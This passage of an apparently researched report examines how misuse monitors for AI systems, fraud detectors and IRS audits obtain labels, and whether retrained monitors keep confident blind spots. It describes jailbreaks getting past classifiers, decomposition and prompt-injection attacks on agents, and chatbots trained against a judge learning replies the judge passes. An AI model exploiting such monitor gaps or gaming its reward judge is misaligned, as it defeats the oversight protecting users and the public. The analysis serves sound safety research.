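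A company can also reduce misses by changing the model. In card testing, criminals make thousands of small charges to see which stolen cards still work. *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*, an article in the industry newsletter WhiteSight, reports Stripe's claim that its older models caught 59% of these attacks on its largest users. A new model that had learned the structure of normal payments from tens of billions of transactions caught 97%, without refusing more genuine payments. These are Stripe's own figures, not results from a controlled study. If they are right, a large share of the attacks had been hidden in the traffic of big merchants, and a better representation of normal payments exposed them.

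### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long checked some cases at random, which the card companies consider impractical. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of IRS audit. Targeted audits examine specific issues on returns that are likely to understate the tax owed. A research programme also audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random from groups defined by income and by the tax credits people claim, and auditors go through these almost line by line.

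The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report nationwide, including people it would never have suspected. This is the main part of the individual "tax gap" estimate. A recent estimate of the total gap, which includes other kinds of unpaid tax, was $441 billion. The IRS also uses the random audits to estimate how much the government wrongly pays out through certain tax credits and to find new kinds of misreporting.

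The IRS also uses the random audits to train a risk model that selects returns for targeted audits, and this use matters most for blind spots. It does not train the model on the results of the targeted audits, so the model's selections do not determine the next model's training data. This is the reverse of the card-fraud loop. The drawback is that the model has only a small number of labels each year and ignores a good deal of information from the other audits.

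Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a single system doing both jobs. Each year it chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and estimated the average misreporting among all of them. Audit results arrived after a delay, so the system chose at random in the first two years. In the table, the average error is how far the estimate was off on average over 20 runs, as a share of the true value, and the spread is the standard deviation between runs. An audit counts as "no change" if it found less than $200.

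| How the system chose returns | Revenue found | Average error | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted revenue only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4 | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |

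Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted revenue found the most money, though the uncertainty ranges of all methods except fully random selection overlap. The estimate of misreporting from these highest-revenue audits was off by 16.4%, which would be $72 billion on a total of $441 billion. Making 10% of the audits random reduced the error to 6.1% and lowered revenue by about 5%.

Using only the random 10% for the estimate removes the bias in principle, but with just 60 audits a year, a single estimate could easily be off by a third. Henderson and colleagues designed adaptive bin sampling, which groups returns by predicted revenue and draws more from the high groups, while giving returns in the low groups a known chance of selection. It found about as much money as the mixed method, and its estimates varied less than those from the random 10% alone.

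The cost of exploration here is about the same size as in the card study. Henderson and colleagues view exploration more favourably because they also count the accuracy of the estimate that the IRS is legally required to provide. Random checks are also far more productive in tax. In this sample, 47% of random audits found at least $200, while only one in 500 random checks of card payments finds fraud.

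That difference may also explain why the method with no deliberate exploration did so well. Henderson and colleagues suggest that its predictions were noisy and the returns changed from year to year, so it audited many returns that a random sample would also have included. They warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. The simulated system audited about one return in 17, while Carcillo and colleagues' investigators checked one payment in 2,000.

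Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. Fewer are being done, and there is pressure to cut the programme further. Random audits also miss some evasion. Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that even these thorough audits may give an inaccurate picture of misreporting by people with high incomes. If an auditor doesn't recognise the evasion in a randomly selected return, the return enters the training data as honest.

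## How misuse monitors of AI systems get new labels

A chatbot company hears about fewer of the cases its monitor misses than a card company does, because people who use a chatbot to plan a crime have no reason to report that the monitor missed it. Developers have described six ways of getting labels, and each can reveal different errors.

| Source of labels | Misses it can reveal | False alarms it can reveal |
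|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | Any kind, at any score, though rare kinds seldom turn up | Any kind |
| Uncertain cases | Those that score near 0.5 | Those that score near 0.5 |
| Flagged cases | None | Any kind |
| User reports | Those that somebody notices and objects to | Those that annoy a user enough to complain |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | Kinds that testers try, at any score | Kinds that testers try |
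| Synthetic examples (artificial cases written for training) | Kinds that somebody thinks to describe | Kinds that somebody thinks to describe |

### Random, high-scoring and uncertain traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model. The model scores a text separately for eight categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hateful threats. Most of these categories are very rare. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

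The pipeline repeats these steps:

1. OpenAI draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal information, and scores the sample with the latest model.
2. Three rules pick cases from the sample in parallel. The first picks at random, the second picks at random among cases that score above a threshold in some category, and the third picks the cases closest to 0.5.
3. OpenAI pools the picks and reweights them according to some of their metadata, to make the selection more varied.
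4. Annotators label the selected cases, following written definitions of each category.
5. Engineers add the labels to the training set and train a new model, which scores the next random sample.

Step 3 weights each group in proportion to the square root of its number of samples. If one group has 10,000 cases and another has 100, the smaller group's share rises from 1% to 9%. Markov and colleagues do not say which metadata they used to form the groups. If it included language, reweighting could increase the share of cases in a neglected language, but only among cases that one of the three rules had already selected. About 5% of the training samples were not in English, and OpenAI had not yet rigorously tested the model on other languages.

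The first rule in step 2 is a random audit, so this pipeline can find confident misses. How fast it finds them depends on the share of labels that go to random cases. OpenAI adjusts this share over time and does not state it. Suppose the three rules split 2,000 labels a round equally, and the model confidently passes a kind of misuse that makes up 0.03% of traffic. The random third would include about one such case every five rounds.

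OpenAI also looks for wrong human labels. Engineers periodically split the training data in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. They audit a random portion of the cases where score and label disagree, and if more than 30% of those labels are wrong, annotators relabel all the disagreements. This can correct the label on a harmful case that an annotator marked as safe, but it can't find harmful cases that annotators haven't seen.

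To test the selection rules, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 production samples, and they used the rules to choose about 2,000 for labelling. They then repeated the procedure, choosing samples only at random.

| Share of selected cases | Random choice | Three rules together |
|---|---|---|
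| Undesired in any category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, three rounds of random choice would add about two hateful threats to the training set, and the three rules would add about 40. The model trained on the actively chosen cases also improved more in every category. These results are a good argument against relying on random choice alone for targets this rare, and they agree with the malware results.

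The experiment doesn't show the effect of uncertainty sampling alone, because the three rules ran together. The second rule by itself would have raised the share of undesired cases, since it draws from cases the model already scores as likely to be harmful. Markov and colleagues list comparing strategies as future work.

The evaluation also provides little evidence about confident misses. Its test set had about 5,500 samples of production traffic. A purely random set of that size would contain about two hateful threats, too few to measure progress on them. If OpenAI enriched the set using an earlier model's scores, misuse that the earlier model confidently passed would be underrepresented in the test set too.

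OpenAI still describes its training data this way in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026), which covers the moderation model it offers free to outside developers. The document lists de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data as parts of a "continuous improvement loop", and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. It doesn't give the current mix of selection rules or a retraining schedule. The model's published test results date from its release in September 2024, so the document doesn't establish whether or how often OpenAI has retrained it since.

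### Synthetic examples and red-teaming

Some categories stayed too rare even after several rounds of active learning. For these, Markov and colleagues gave a language model a few known examples, had it write more, and sent the results to annotators. They had almost no self-harm data to begin with, so they generated the first examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator's age and the type of text.

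Synthetic data improved the detection of self-harm content less than labelled production traffic did. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI designed the synthetic examples mainly to correct biased hate scores. An earlier version of the classifier had confidently misclassified the phrase "black women" as hateful. For hateful content, the same two additions raised the measure from 0.417 to 0.551 and then to 0.843.

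Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from synthetic data. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company first writes a "constitution" that lists which uses are prohibited, which are permitted, and which are permissible but close to the prohibited ones. Anthropic then generates example prompts and replies of each sort and trains classifiers to block the prohibited ones. It doesn't use the monitor's own scores to choose these examples, so a kind of misuse can't drop out of them just because the monitor scores it low. It can still be missing if the constitution and the generated examples don't cover it.

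Red-teamers deliberately look for harmful cases that the monitor passes, whereas score-based rules select cases with high or middling scores. Anthropic pays outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the model's safeguards and the classifiers around it. A successful jailbreak reveals harmful cases that the monitor missed, regardless of how it scored them. But the programme uses a fixed set of questions about the harms that the classifiers target, which at first were only biological weapons, so it would reveal little about fraud or harassment.

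Red-teaming results also depend on what the red-teamers try. OpenAI's internal red-teaming for the 2022 model found two problems, both false alarms. The model gave high hate scores to texts that contained a "#", and high hate and violence scores to texts with words such as "black".

A single discovered attack can produce many labels. Anthropic has a language model write many variants of the attack and trains a classifier on them, aiming to respond within days to weeks. The company reports that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and has a smaller effect on dissimilar ones. The many variants also make it less likely that older, wrong labels will outnumber the correct ones.

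### Reports from users

Users can press a thumbs-down button to tell Anthropic about harmful replies, according to the company's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*. Anthropic also planned to collect user feedback on its classifiers' false alarms.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from such reports without retraining the guardrail, a monitor that can block what it classifies as harmful. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the reported mistakes into general policies in plain English, such as one that allows the sharing of public information. Where similar cases have different right answers, the system adds narrower rules for each answer. For each new case, it adds the policies and rules that seem relevant to the guardrail's prompt.

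A wrong report could lead to a bad policy, so LiSA requires more evidence before using one. If s reports support a policy and c contradict it, LiSA models the policy's unknown accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. It uses the policy only if the accuracy is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.55. With no contradictions, the distribution's 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which is 0.549 after four supporting reports and 0.607 after five. A policy therefore needs at least five supporting reports, and more if any contradict it.

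Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to AI agents. Each test ran for five to ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day. With one of the two guardrail models they tried, average F1 on separate test cases rose from 0.818 without adaptation to 0.962 on the last day. When they randomly flipped 20% of the reported labels, F1 still reached 0.917.

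The simulation gives LiSA much more feedback than real use would. At the end of each day, LiSA receives the correct label for every case it got wrong, which implies that it got every other case right. In apple-tasting terms, this is full feedback. Real users would report only some mistakes, and which ones they report would depend on who was harmed. Someone whose medical details an agent leaks may find out and complain, but someone the agent helps commit fraud will not. Flipping labels at random doesn't test the effect of this selective reporting, because every mistake still produces a report.

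Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically noisy. The five-report rule sensibly protects against bad reports, but it would delay the response to a rare kind of misuse that only one person had noticed.

### A second model as reviewer

Another model can judge cases that the monitor passed. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. A small, fast language model compares each request and reply with written lists of allowed and blocked intents. A stronger model checks the small model's decisions on unlabelled production traffic by judging the same interactions without seeing those decisions. Independent adjudicators then decide the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

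Comparing the guardrail's verdicts with a stronger model's can reveal a confident miss, because the stronger model's verdict does not depend on the guardrail's score. If both models make the same mistake, only the sample of cases where they agree can reveal it. Language models may well share mistakes, so the size of that sample matters.

Developers or security analysts also periodically review misclassified interactions found in production. They usually correct the guardrail by editing its lists rather than retraining the classifier. Editing has an advantage because one new line can cover a whole kind of misuse without having to outweigh thousands of old labels, though someone still has to find the first case.

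The choice of list can also determine whether a guardrail blocks unfamiliar requests or lets them through. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, a guardrail with only a list of blocked intents caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job. With only a list of allowed intents, refined once after a review of its errors, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of requests outside the job. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages, 3.6% compared with 8.7%. If a guardrail blocks whatever it doesn't recognise, an unfamiliar kind of request produces a flagged case that a reviewer can see. This resembles the easy version of apple tasting, in which only one kind of case is harmless. A list of allowed intents suits a ride-booking agent better than a general chatbot, whose legitimate uses nobody could list.

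Refining on the benchmark was easier than it would be in deployment, because Pal and colleagues knew the right answer for every message and so could see every miss. In production, they report wrongly allowing less than 2% and wrongly blocking less than 1%.

Anthropic likewise runs slower monitors after the conversation. These can be more accurate because they don't have to block misuse in real time. The company uses them to estimate how often misuse gets past its real-time classifiers, and sometimes to find jailbreaks to train against.

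A second model can find misuse only in the cases that reach it. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan in which a model that is cheap to run might scan content and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for real-time blocking, in which light classifiers screen all traffic and escalate only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier never checks the rest. If engineers retrained the first stage only on the second stage's verdicts, they would be doing flagged-only labelling with a model as the reviewer. However, the first stage can use a much lower threshold than a monitor that sends its alarms to people, so fewer cases of misuse would fall below it.

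### What developers have not disclosed

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, which covers its consumer products, says the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a privacy policy under which this applies even to people who have opted out of training. An older Anthropic help page, *I want to opt out of my prompts and results being used*, also allowed training on material that users had reported.

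These terms could themselves create a gap. If a person has opted out and the monitor doesn't flag a harmful conversation, the company may not be allowed to train on it. Labels from users who opt out would then come mostly from flagged conversations, even if the company sampled everyone else's at random. The size of the gap depends on what "flagged for safety review" covers, which could include more than a classifier's alarms.

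Anthropic may train its monitors on more than flagged cases. The October 2024 plan was to update the classifiers regularly with data from offline monitoring, incident response, the bug bounty and red-teaming. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated statement, adds that people review cases to audit the automated systems and to decide "edge cases". Anthropic's enforcement team also regularly audits the classifiers. The statement does not specify whether those audits include conversations that the classifiers passed, which is where any confident misses would be.

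Account-level detection could also supply labels for messages that the classifiers passed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company summarizes many interactions together, which can expose an operation whose individual messages look harmless. Anthropic also groups conversations by topic, looks for unusual spikes in account activity, and watches hacker forums for signs of misuse that its detection systems might miss. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. After banning an account, investigators could label the account's messages that the classifiers had passed, as fraud investigators check a blocked card's other payments. The safeguards post does not say whether they do this, or how Anthropic chooses cases for retraining.

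OpenAI has disclosed its selection rules but not how many examples it labels under each rule. Anthropic has named many sources of labels, but its descriptions of its safeguards don't include how many cases people review, what share of those the monitor had passed, or how often engineers retrain the monitor. Without those figures, an outsider can't calculate how long a harmful case that the monitor confidently passed would go unreviewed at either company.

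## Whether misuse monitors inherit the blind spots

A misuse monitor will keep a blind spot through retraining if four things are true of some kind of misuse:

1. The monitor scores it as safe with high confidence.
2. The selection rule doesn't send it to reviewers.
3. Nobody outside the review process tells the operator about it.
4. Retraining on the cases that reviewers did see doesn't raise its scores.

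A monitor inherits a blind spot only if all four claims hold for the same kind of misuse, so it may inherit one blind spot and lose another. The evidence is strongest for confident misses, which researchers have measured directly. The other three claims depend on how each operator works and on how much a monitor learns from related cases.

### Confident misses in current judges

The most detailed measurements concern Jev, a commercial judge that reads a user's message and a chatbot's reply and returns the probability p that the reply is harmful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev with a confidence gate, a common way to save money. The gate accepts the judge's verdict when the judge is confident and sends other replies to a stronger, more expensive model. They defined confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p and set the gate at 0.93, so replies that scored between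 0.07 and 0.93 went to the stronger model. On 100 practice cases, this was the lowest setting at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts were right.

The main test used 1,609 human-labelled replies, 267 of them harmful. The judgments of Jev, the judge, were uncertain for 19.4% of the replies. Among the rest, Jev judged 30 harmful replies to be harmless, which is 11.2% of all the harmful replies, and raised no false alarms. If retraining corrected every other error but left these 30, Jev's recall would be 89%.

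The 30 misses are consistent with Jev being well calibrated. It gave about 1,300 verdicts with a confidence of 93% or more, and 2.3% of them were wrong, which is within the 7% that this confidence allows.

Lee and colleagues ran the same test on two open guard models, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard. They set each gate to hold back the same share of replies as Jev's so that the comparison would be fair.

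| | Jev | Llama-Guard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident misses, 19.4% held back | 30 (11.2%) | 29 (10.9%) | 33 (12.4%) |
| Confident false alarms, 19.4% held back | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Confident misses, 30% held back | 15 (5.6%) | 20 (7.5%) | 26 (9.7%) |
| Jev's 30 misses that the model also missed | – | 15 | 16 |
| Overlap expected if errors were independent | – | about 3 | about 4 |

Multiplying Jev's 30 misses by the other model's miss rate gives the overlap expected if their misses were independent. The actual overlap is four to five times as large, so the misses aren't random errors by one product. The judges may all have the same gap in their training data. The replies may also be borderline or wrongly labelled as harmful, in which case passing them would be reasonable.

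Such errors may also cluster. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yixuan Liu in which judges of this type, including Jev, had high average accuracy that could hide whole groups of attacks they confidently labelled safe. Such a group is closer to a blind spot than 30 scattered replies are.

A stricter gate, set at a confidence of 0.99, reduced Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful replies, or about five, but it sent 63% of all replies to the second judge. An operator might be able to handle that volume with a model as the second judge, but not with people.

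The misses also persisted in the next version of Jev, which made 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms. On each dataset, the two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of cases. This is weak evidence about whether monitors inherit blind spots, because a developer can update a model in many ways that don't involve reviewed cases.

### Training a chatbot against the judge

Lee and colleagues also used Jev to train two small open chatbots, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, by rewarding replies that Jev scored as harmless. A chatbot trained this way may learn to produce harmful replies that the judge passes, rather than learning to be less harmful. To check for this, they had another judge, Qwen3Guard, score the replies without affecting the reward, and counted the harmful replies that Jev confidently passed.

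In the main run, the share of replies to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The share that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful but Jev confidently passed fell proportionally less, from 1.48% to 0.54%, so Jev's confident misses grew from 14% of the harmful replies to 18%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the run with a different random seed, the misses' share grew from 12.5% to 32%.

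The same pattern appeared in most of the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Passed harm fell in all 11, although in four the drop was small enough to be chance. Its share of the remaining harm rose in nine. With gpt-oss as the reference judge instead, passed harm fell in ten of the 11.

The result depended on the form of the reward. When the chatbot's reward was a yes-or-no verdict from Jev instead of a probability, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With WildGuard's probability as the reward, passed harm as measured by gpt-oss rose clearly in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%, but it barely changed in either run as measured by Qwen3Guard.

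All of these rates depend on another model's harm labels, and human annotators disagreed with those labels. Two annotators read 200 late replies from two of the Llama runs. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". The rates of confident misses based on the reference judges were therefore seven to nine times too high. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. These results make it more plausible that the shared misses were borderline cases, although the audit did not cover the original 30 replies.

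Training changed the chatbots in Lee and colleagues' study, but the researchers never retrained the judge, Jev, on reviewed cases. The study is therefore good evidence that judges have blind spots, but it provides no evidence about whether a retrained judge would inherit them.

### Whether reviewers see the misses

Uncertainty sampling and flagged-only labelling keep confident misses from reviewers because they select only uncertain or flagged cases. All 30 of Jev's confident misses scored below 0.07. Retraining Jev on the second judge's verdicts would amount to uncertainty sampling with a very wide band, almost a fifth of all replies, but the band would still contain none of the 30.

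It is harder to find out which rules operators use. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, describes pure uncertainty sampling. To sort attack prompts into categories, a labelling tool trained a simple classifier and repeatedly selected the prompt closest to the classifier's decision boundary for labelling, until each category had 100 to 200 labels. The selected prompts were often edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English with another language for the non-English category.

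The first few labels came from a random sample or, for very rare categories, from a search for prompts similar to a chosen text. If neither method found a particular kind of attack, and the classifier then confidently rejected it, it could stay unlabelled. But these classifiers were used to analyse a collection of more than 270,000 prompts, not to guard a system, and they weren't retrained month after month.

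Whether a misuse monitor keeps its blind spots depends on how the company chooses cases for human review. OpenAI's pipeline also sends reviewers some random cases, so they should eventually find the blind spots, though how long that would take is unknown. Outsiders don't know how most other companies choose cases, so saying that a particular company's monitor keeps its blind spots is usually a guess.

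### Who else could label them

Someone else might report a kind of misuse that the monitor's own reviewers never see. For example, cardholders dispute payments that a fraud detector passed, and antivirus companies identify malicious files that a malware detector scored as safe.

Content moderation has a similar channel in user reports. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) uses them to calculate a minimum number of misses. Let C be the number of corrections, meaning distinct items that the platform left up and then removed after a report, though neither the evidence nor the rules had changed. Each correction counts as a miss, so the platform missed at least C items. If up to a share δ of the corrections might not be real misses, the minimum falls to (1 − δ)C. With 200 corrections and a δ of 10%, the platform missed at least 180 items.

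Reporters are not a random sample, but that can only make the true number higher than the bound. The bound's weakness for blind spots is that if nobody reports a certain kind of misuse, it adds nothing to C and the platform gets no label for it.

Card fraud and malware are easier to trace to the case the detector scored than much AI misuse is. A bank statement lists each payment, so a complaint identifies the exact one, and an antivirus verdict applies to the file itself. Much AI misuse does its harm outside the conversation, to someone who never saw it. There appears to be no published survey of which kinds of AI misuse lead to reports, but for some common kinds we can work out whether and how a report would lead back to the conversation.

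| Misuse | Who might notice | Link back to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or dangerous reply to the user | The user | Direct, if the user reports the reply |
| Outsider hijacks an agent and takes its user's data | The user or the data's owner | The agent's log, if the operator kept it |
| Scam message written with a chatbot | The victim | Usually none in the message |
| Malicious program written with a chatbot | An antivirus company | Usually none in the file |
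| Help with planning an attack | Perhaps nobody until the attack | Perhaps a police investigation |

The hijacked agent is the closest match to card fraud, because the account holder is the victim and has a reason to complain. In the last three rows, the user is the offender. Operators could sometimes find the conversations behind these offenses by searching stored conversations for the text of reported scams or the code of known malware, but only if other companies or the police shared that material and the operator had kept the conversations.

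So the third claim is probably false for the first two rows and often true for the rest. This conclusion is based on how each crime works, and nobody seems to have counted the reports.

An operator could instead ask a stronger model to look at confident passes, but the audit by Lee and colleagues suggests that this may catch few of the harmful ones. Jev had confidently passed ten replies in the audit that the final human label marked as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in their experiments, flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the same one. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine harmful replies that Jev was unsure about.

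If the human labels are right, a stronger model is useful for reviewing cases the judge is unsure about, but nearly useless when the judge is confident. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only ten replies from one chatbot, and the annotators never agreed that any of them was harmful. The stronger models may therefore have been right not to flag them.

### Whether pretrained models recognise unfamiliar misuse

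The best reason to doubt that blind spots persist is that developers now build monitors on large language models. Unlike the small linear classifiers in the older experiments, these models have already trained on text covering most kinds of harm before anyone labels a case for the monitor. An unfamiliar kind of misuse might therefore never get a score near zero, or a few labels for related misuse might be enough to raise its score.

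BELLS, a benchmark of misuse detection, gives this reply some support. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) assembled 990 undisguised prompts, ranging from benign to harmful and covering 11 kinds of harm, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. They compared specialised products that companies offer for screening prompts with general models asked only whether a prompt was harmful.

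The general models did better than the specialised products. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and itself relied on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful prompts, whether or not they were disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Meta's Prompt Guard detected 4.9% of the disguised prompts. None of the general models had extra training for the task, so their performance did not depend on any reviewer's labels.

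The results are less reassuring when broken down by kind of harm. All six general models detected every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On harmful requests for expert advice, the best general models, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, each detected 30%, and DeepSeek V3 detected 3.3%. Two specialised systems did better, Llama Guard 4 with 46.7% and Lakera with 43.3%. Broad training had raised the average but left a category in which models from six different companies all did poorly. The cause may be a disagreement about what counts as harmful, which a written policy could fix, but an operator would first have to notice the problem.

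Mariaccia and colleagues recorded verdicts but not confidence, so some of those misses may have been close to the boundary, where uncertainty sampling would find them. The percentages also suggest only about 30 prompts per category. The figures for specialised products may be unreliable, since one of them, LLM Guard, detected 79.9% of harmful prompts in the overall results but no more than 3.3% for any kind of harm in the breakdown. The general models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of that period. Current ones are probably better, though nobody outside the large AI companies could test the monitors those companies use.

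### The same model with a different question

A monitor can also fail at something its underlying model can recognise. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) collected about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, covering two threats. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless. In a prompt injection, someone else plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

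The scores here are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. A Gemma 4 monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of its tasks scored 0.96 on decomposition attacks and 0.52 on prompt injections. When the same model read the same conversation but rated the agent's latest action, it scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.985 on prompt injections.

The monitor's 0.52 on prompt injection mostly reflects false alarms. In the harmless injection records, the agent receives the planted instruction and refuses it, yet the monitor flagged 63% of these records even at its strictest threshold. Reviewers of flagged cases would see those errors on the first day. The result shows that skill at detecting one threat may not carry over to another, but it isn't evidence of a blind spot, where the monitor would confidently miss attacks.

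It also complicates the fourth claim, because the fix was a new question and needed no new labels or retraining. But someone still has to notice a failure before an engineer can correct it, as with the lists of intents that steer Uber's guardrail.

The records are partly artificial because Gemma wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools. Pramod and colleagues repeated the main comparison with other models to check that the results did not depend on Gemma judging its own writing. They did not retrain any monitor.

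### What CARE learns from selective review

The closest thing to a test of the fourth claim is a system called CARE. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, designed it to decide when a person should check an AI model's verdict and to learn from each check. For every case it does the following:

1. The AI model gives a score.
2. CARE corrects the score, using what people decided in similar cases.
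3. If confidence in the corrected verdict is above a threshold, CARE accepts it.
4. Otherwise a person decides, and CARE uses the decision to improve later corrections and to reset the threshold.

In the published experiments, people saw only cases at or below the threshold, so CARE learned from a form of uncertainty sampling.

Its correction has a feature that plain uncertainty sampling lacks. In one version, the corrected score is

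Φ[(Φ⁻¹(s) + m) / √(1 + v)],

where s is the original score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correction that CARE expects for the case is m, and v is its uncertainty about that correction. When a case is unlike anything people have checked, v is large, and the score moves towards 0.5. A score of 0.002 with m = 0 becomes 0.02 if v is 1 and 0.10 if v is 4, which might be enough to get it reviewed. If people have found misuse in similar cases, m is positive, and an m of 3 with no uncertainty would raise 0.002 to 0.55.

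The score for unfamiliar misuse can therefore become less confident even if no example of that misuse has been labelled, provided that CARE detects it as unfamiliar. Misuse that resembles ordinary messages would have a small v and an m near zero, so its score would hardly change.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested CARE with eight existing hate speech detectors on a stream of 7,054 human-labeled texts written by language models. They set aside another 784 texts without looking at the labels. With a target of at most 5% wrong decisions, CARE sent between 16% and 30% of the stream to people. Its corrections reduced the detectors' errors on those 784 texts by between 15.5% and 70.5%.

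That rules out the strongest form of the fourth claim, which is that labels for uncertain cases teach a monitor nothing about other cases. The weaker form could still be true, because the error rate combines misses with false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many confident misses remained. Four of the eight detectors were also initially wrong on more than a third of texts, and errors that common are easy to find with almost any rule for choosing which texts to label.

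CARE also has people review a far larger share of cases than a monitor's operator could. It starts with a cautious threshold, so its first labels probably include many cases on which the detector was confident. With Perspective, one of the eight detectors, people checked 41% of the first 500 texts and 17% of the last 500. In the running example, the operator can review 0.5% of the monitor's cases.

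### Confident misses in the driving experiment

The results of another CARE experiment separate confident misses from other errors, though the experiment concerns self-driving cars rather than misuse. The task was to predict whether a car would come within one second of a collision. A low-compute simulation made the first prediction, and a more realistic one supplied the correct answer in place of a human reviewer. Zhang and colleagues divided 2,000 held-out scenarios into regions according to the low-compute simulation's prediction. The averages below combine those regions into three groups.

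| Cheap simulation's prediction | Scenarios | Error before CARE | Error after CARE | Sent for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision within one second | 346 | 37.0% | 14.9% | 55% |
| Possible collision, but later | 694 | 9.4% | 6.7% | 23% |
| No collision at all | 960 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 11% |

CARE removed more than half of the errors in the first group, where every original error was a false alarm. It removed almost none in the last group, where the low-compute simulation had classified every scenario as safe with near certainty, so every original error was a confident miss.

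This is what the inheritance argument predicts, but the selection rule may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues also trained a fixed version of CARE on 2,000 correctly labeled scenarios in random order, so its labels did not depend on any score. The version that learned from selected cases reduced errors more than the fixed version in every region, including those with the confident misses, though it had used more labels by the end, about 2,660. Still, if 2,000 random labels could not correct the confident misses, CARE's information about each scenario was probably too poor to predict them.

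CARE did catch some of them by sending 11% of the last group for checking. This found about a third of the errors that its corrected predictions would have contained there, roughly three times as many as random checks would have found. But although CARE caught these errors, it did not get much better at avoiding new ones.

CARE guarantees that its final decisions, including those made by people, will be wrong no more often than a chosen rate. This offers very little protection against rare misuse. Misuse makes up 0.6% of the traffic in the running example, so a monitor that flagged nothing would meet a target of 1%. The guarantee also assumes that cases keep coming from the same distribution, which excludes drift, and that reviewers are always right.

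### No direct test of inheritance

The claim that misuse monitors inherit these blind spots is an inference. A short search found no study that retrains an AI misuse monitor under different selection rules and then counts its misses on a random sample. But current judges are confident in some of their misses, and uncertainty-based selection rules skip such cases when choosing data for retraining. The evidence for how this affects the retrained model comes from experiments on text classifiers and malware detectors.

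The inference that misuse monitors inherit these blind spots is strongest for misuse that looks like ordinary use to the monitor and has no victim who can complain. It is weakest for misuse that resembles what reviewers already see, because the results on hate speech suggest that labels carry over to similar cases.

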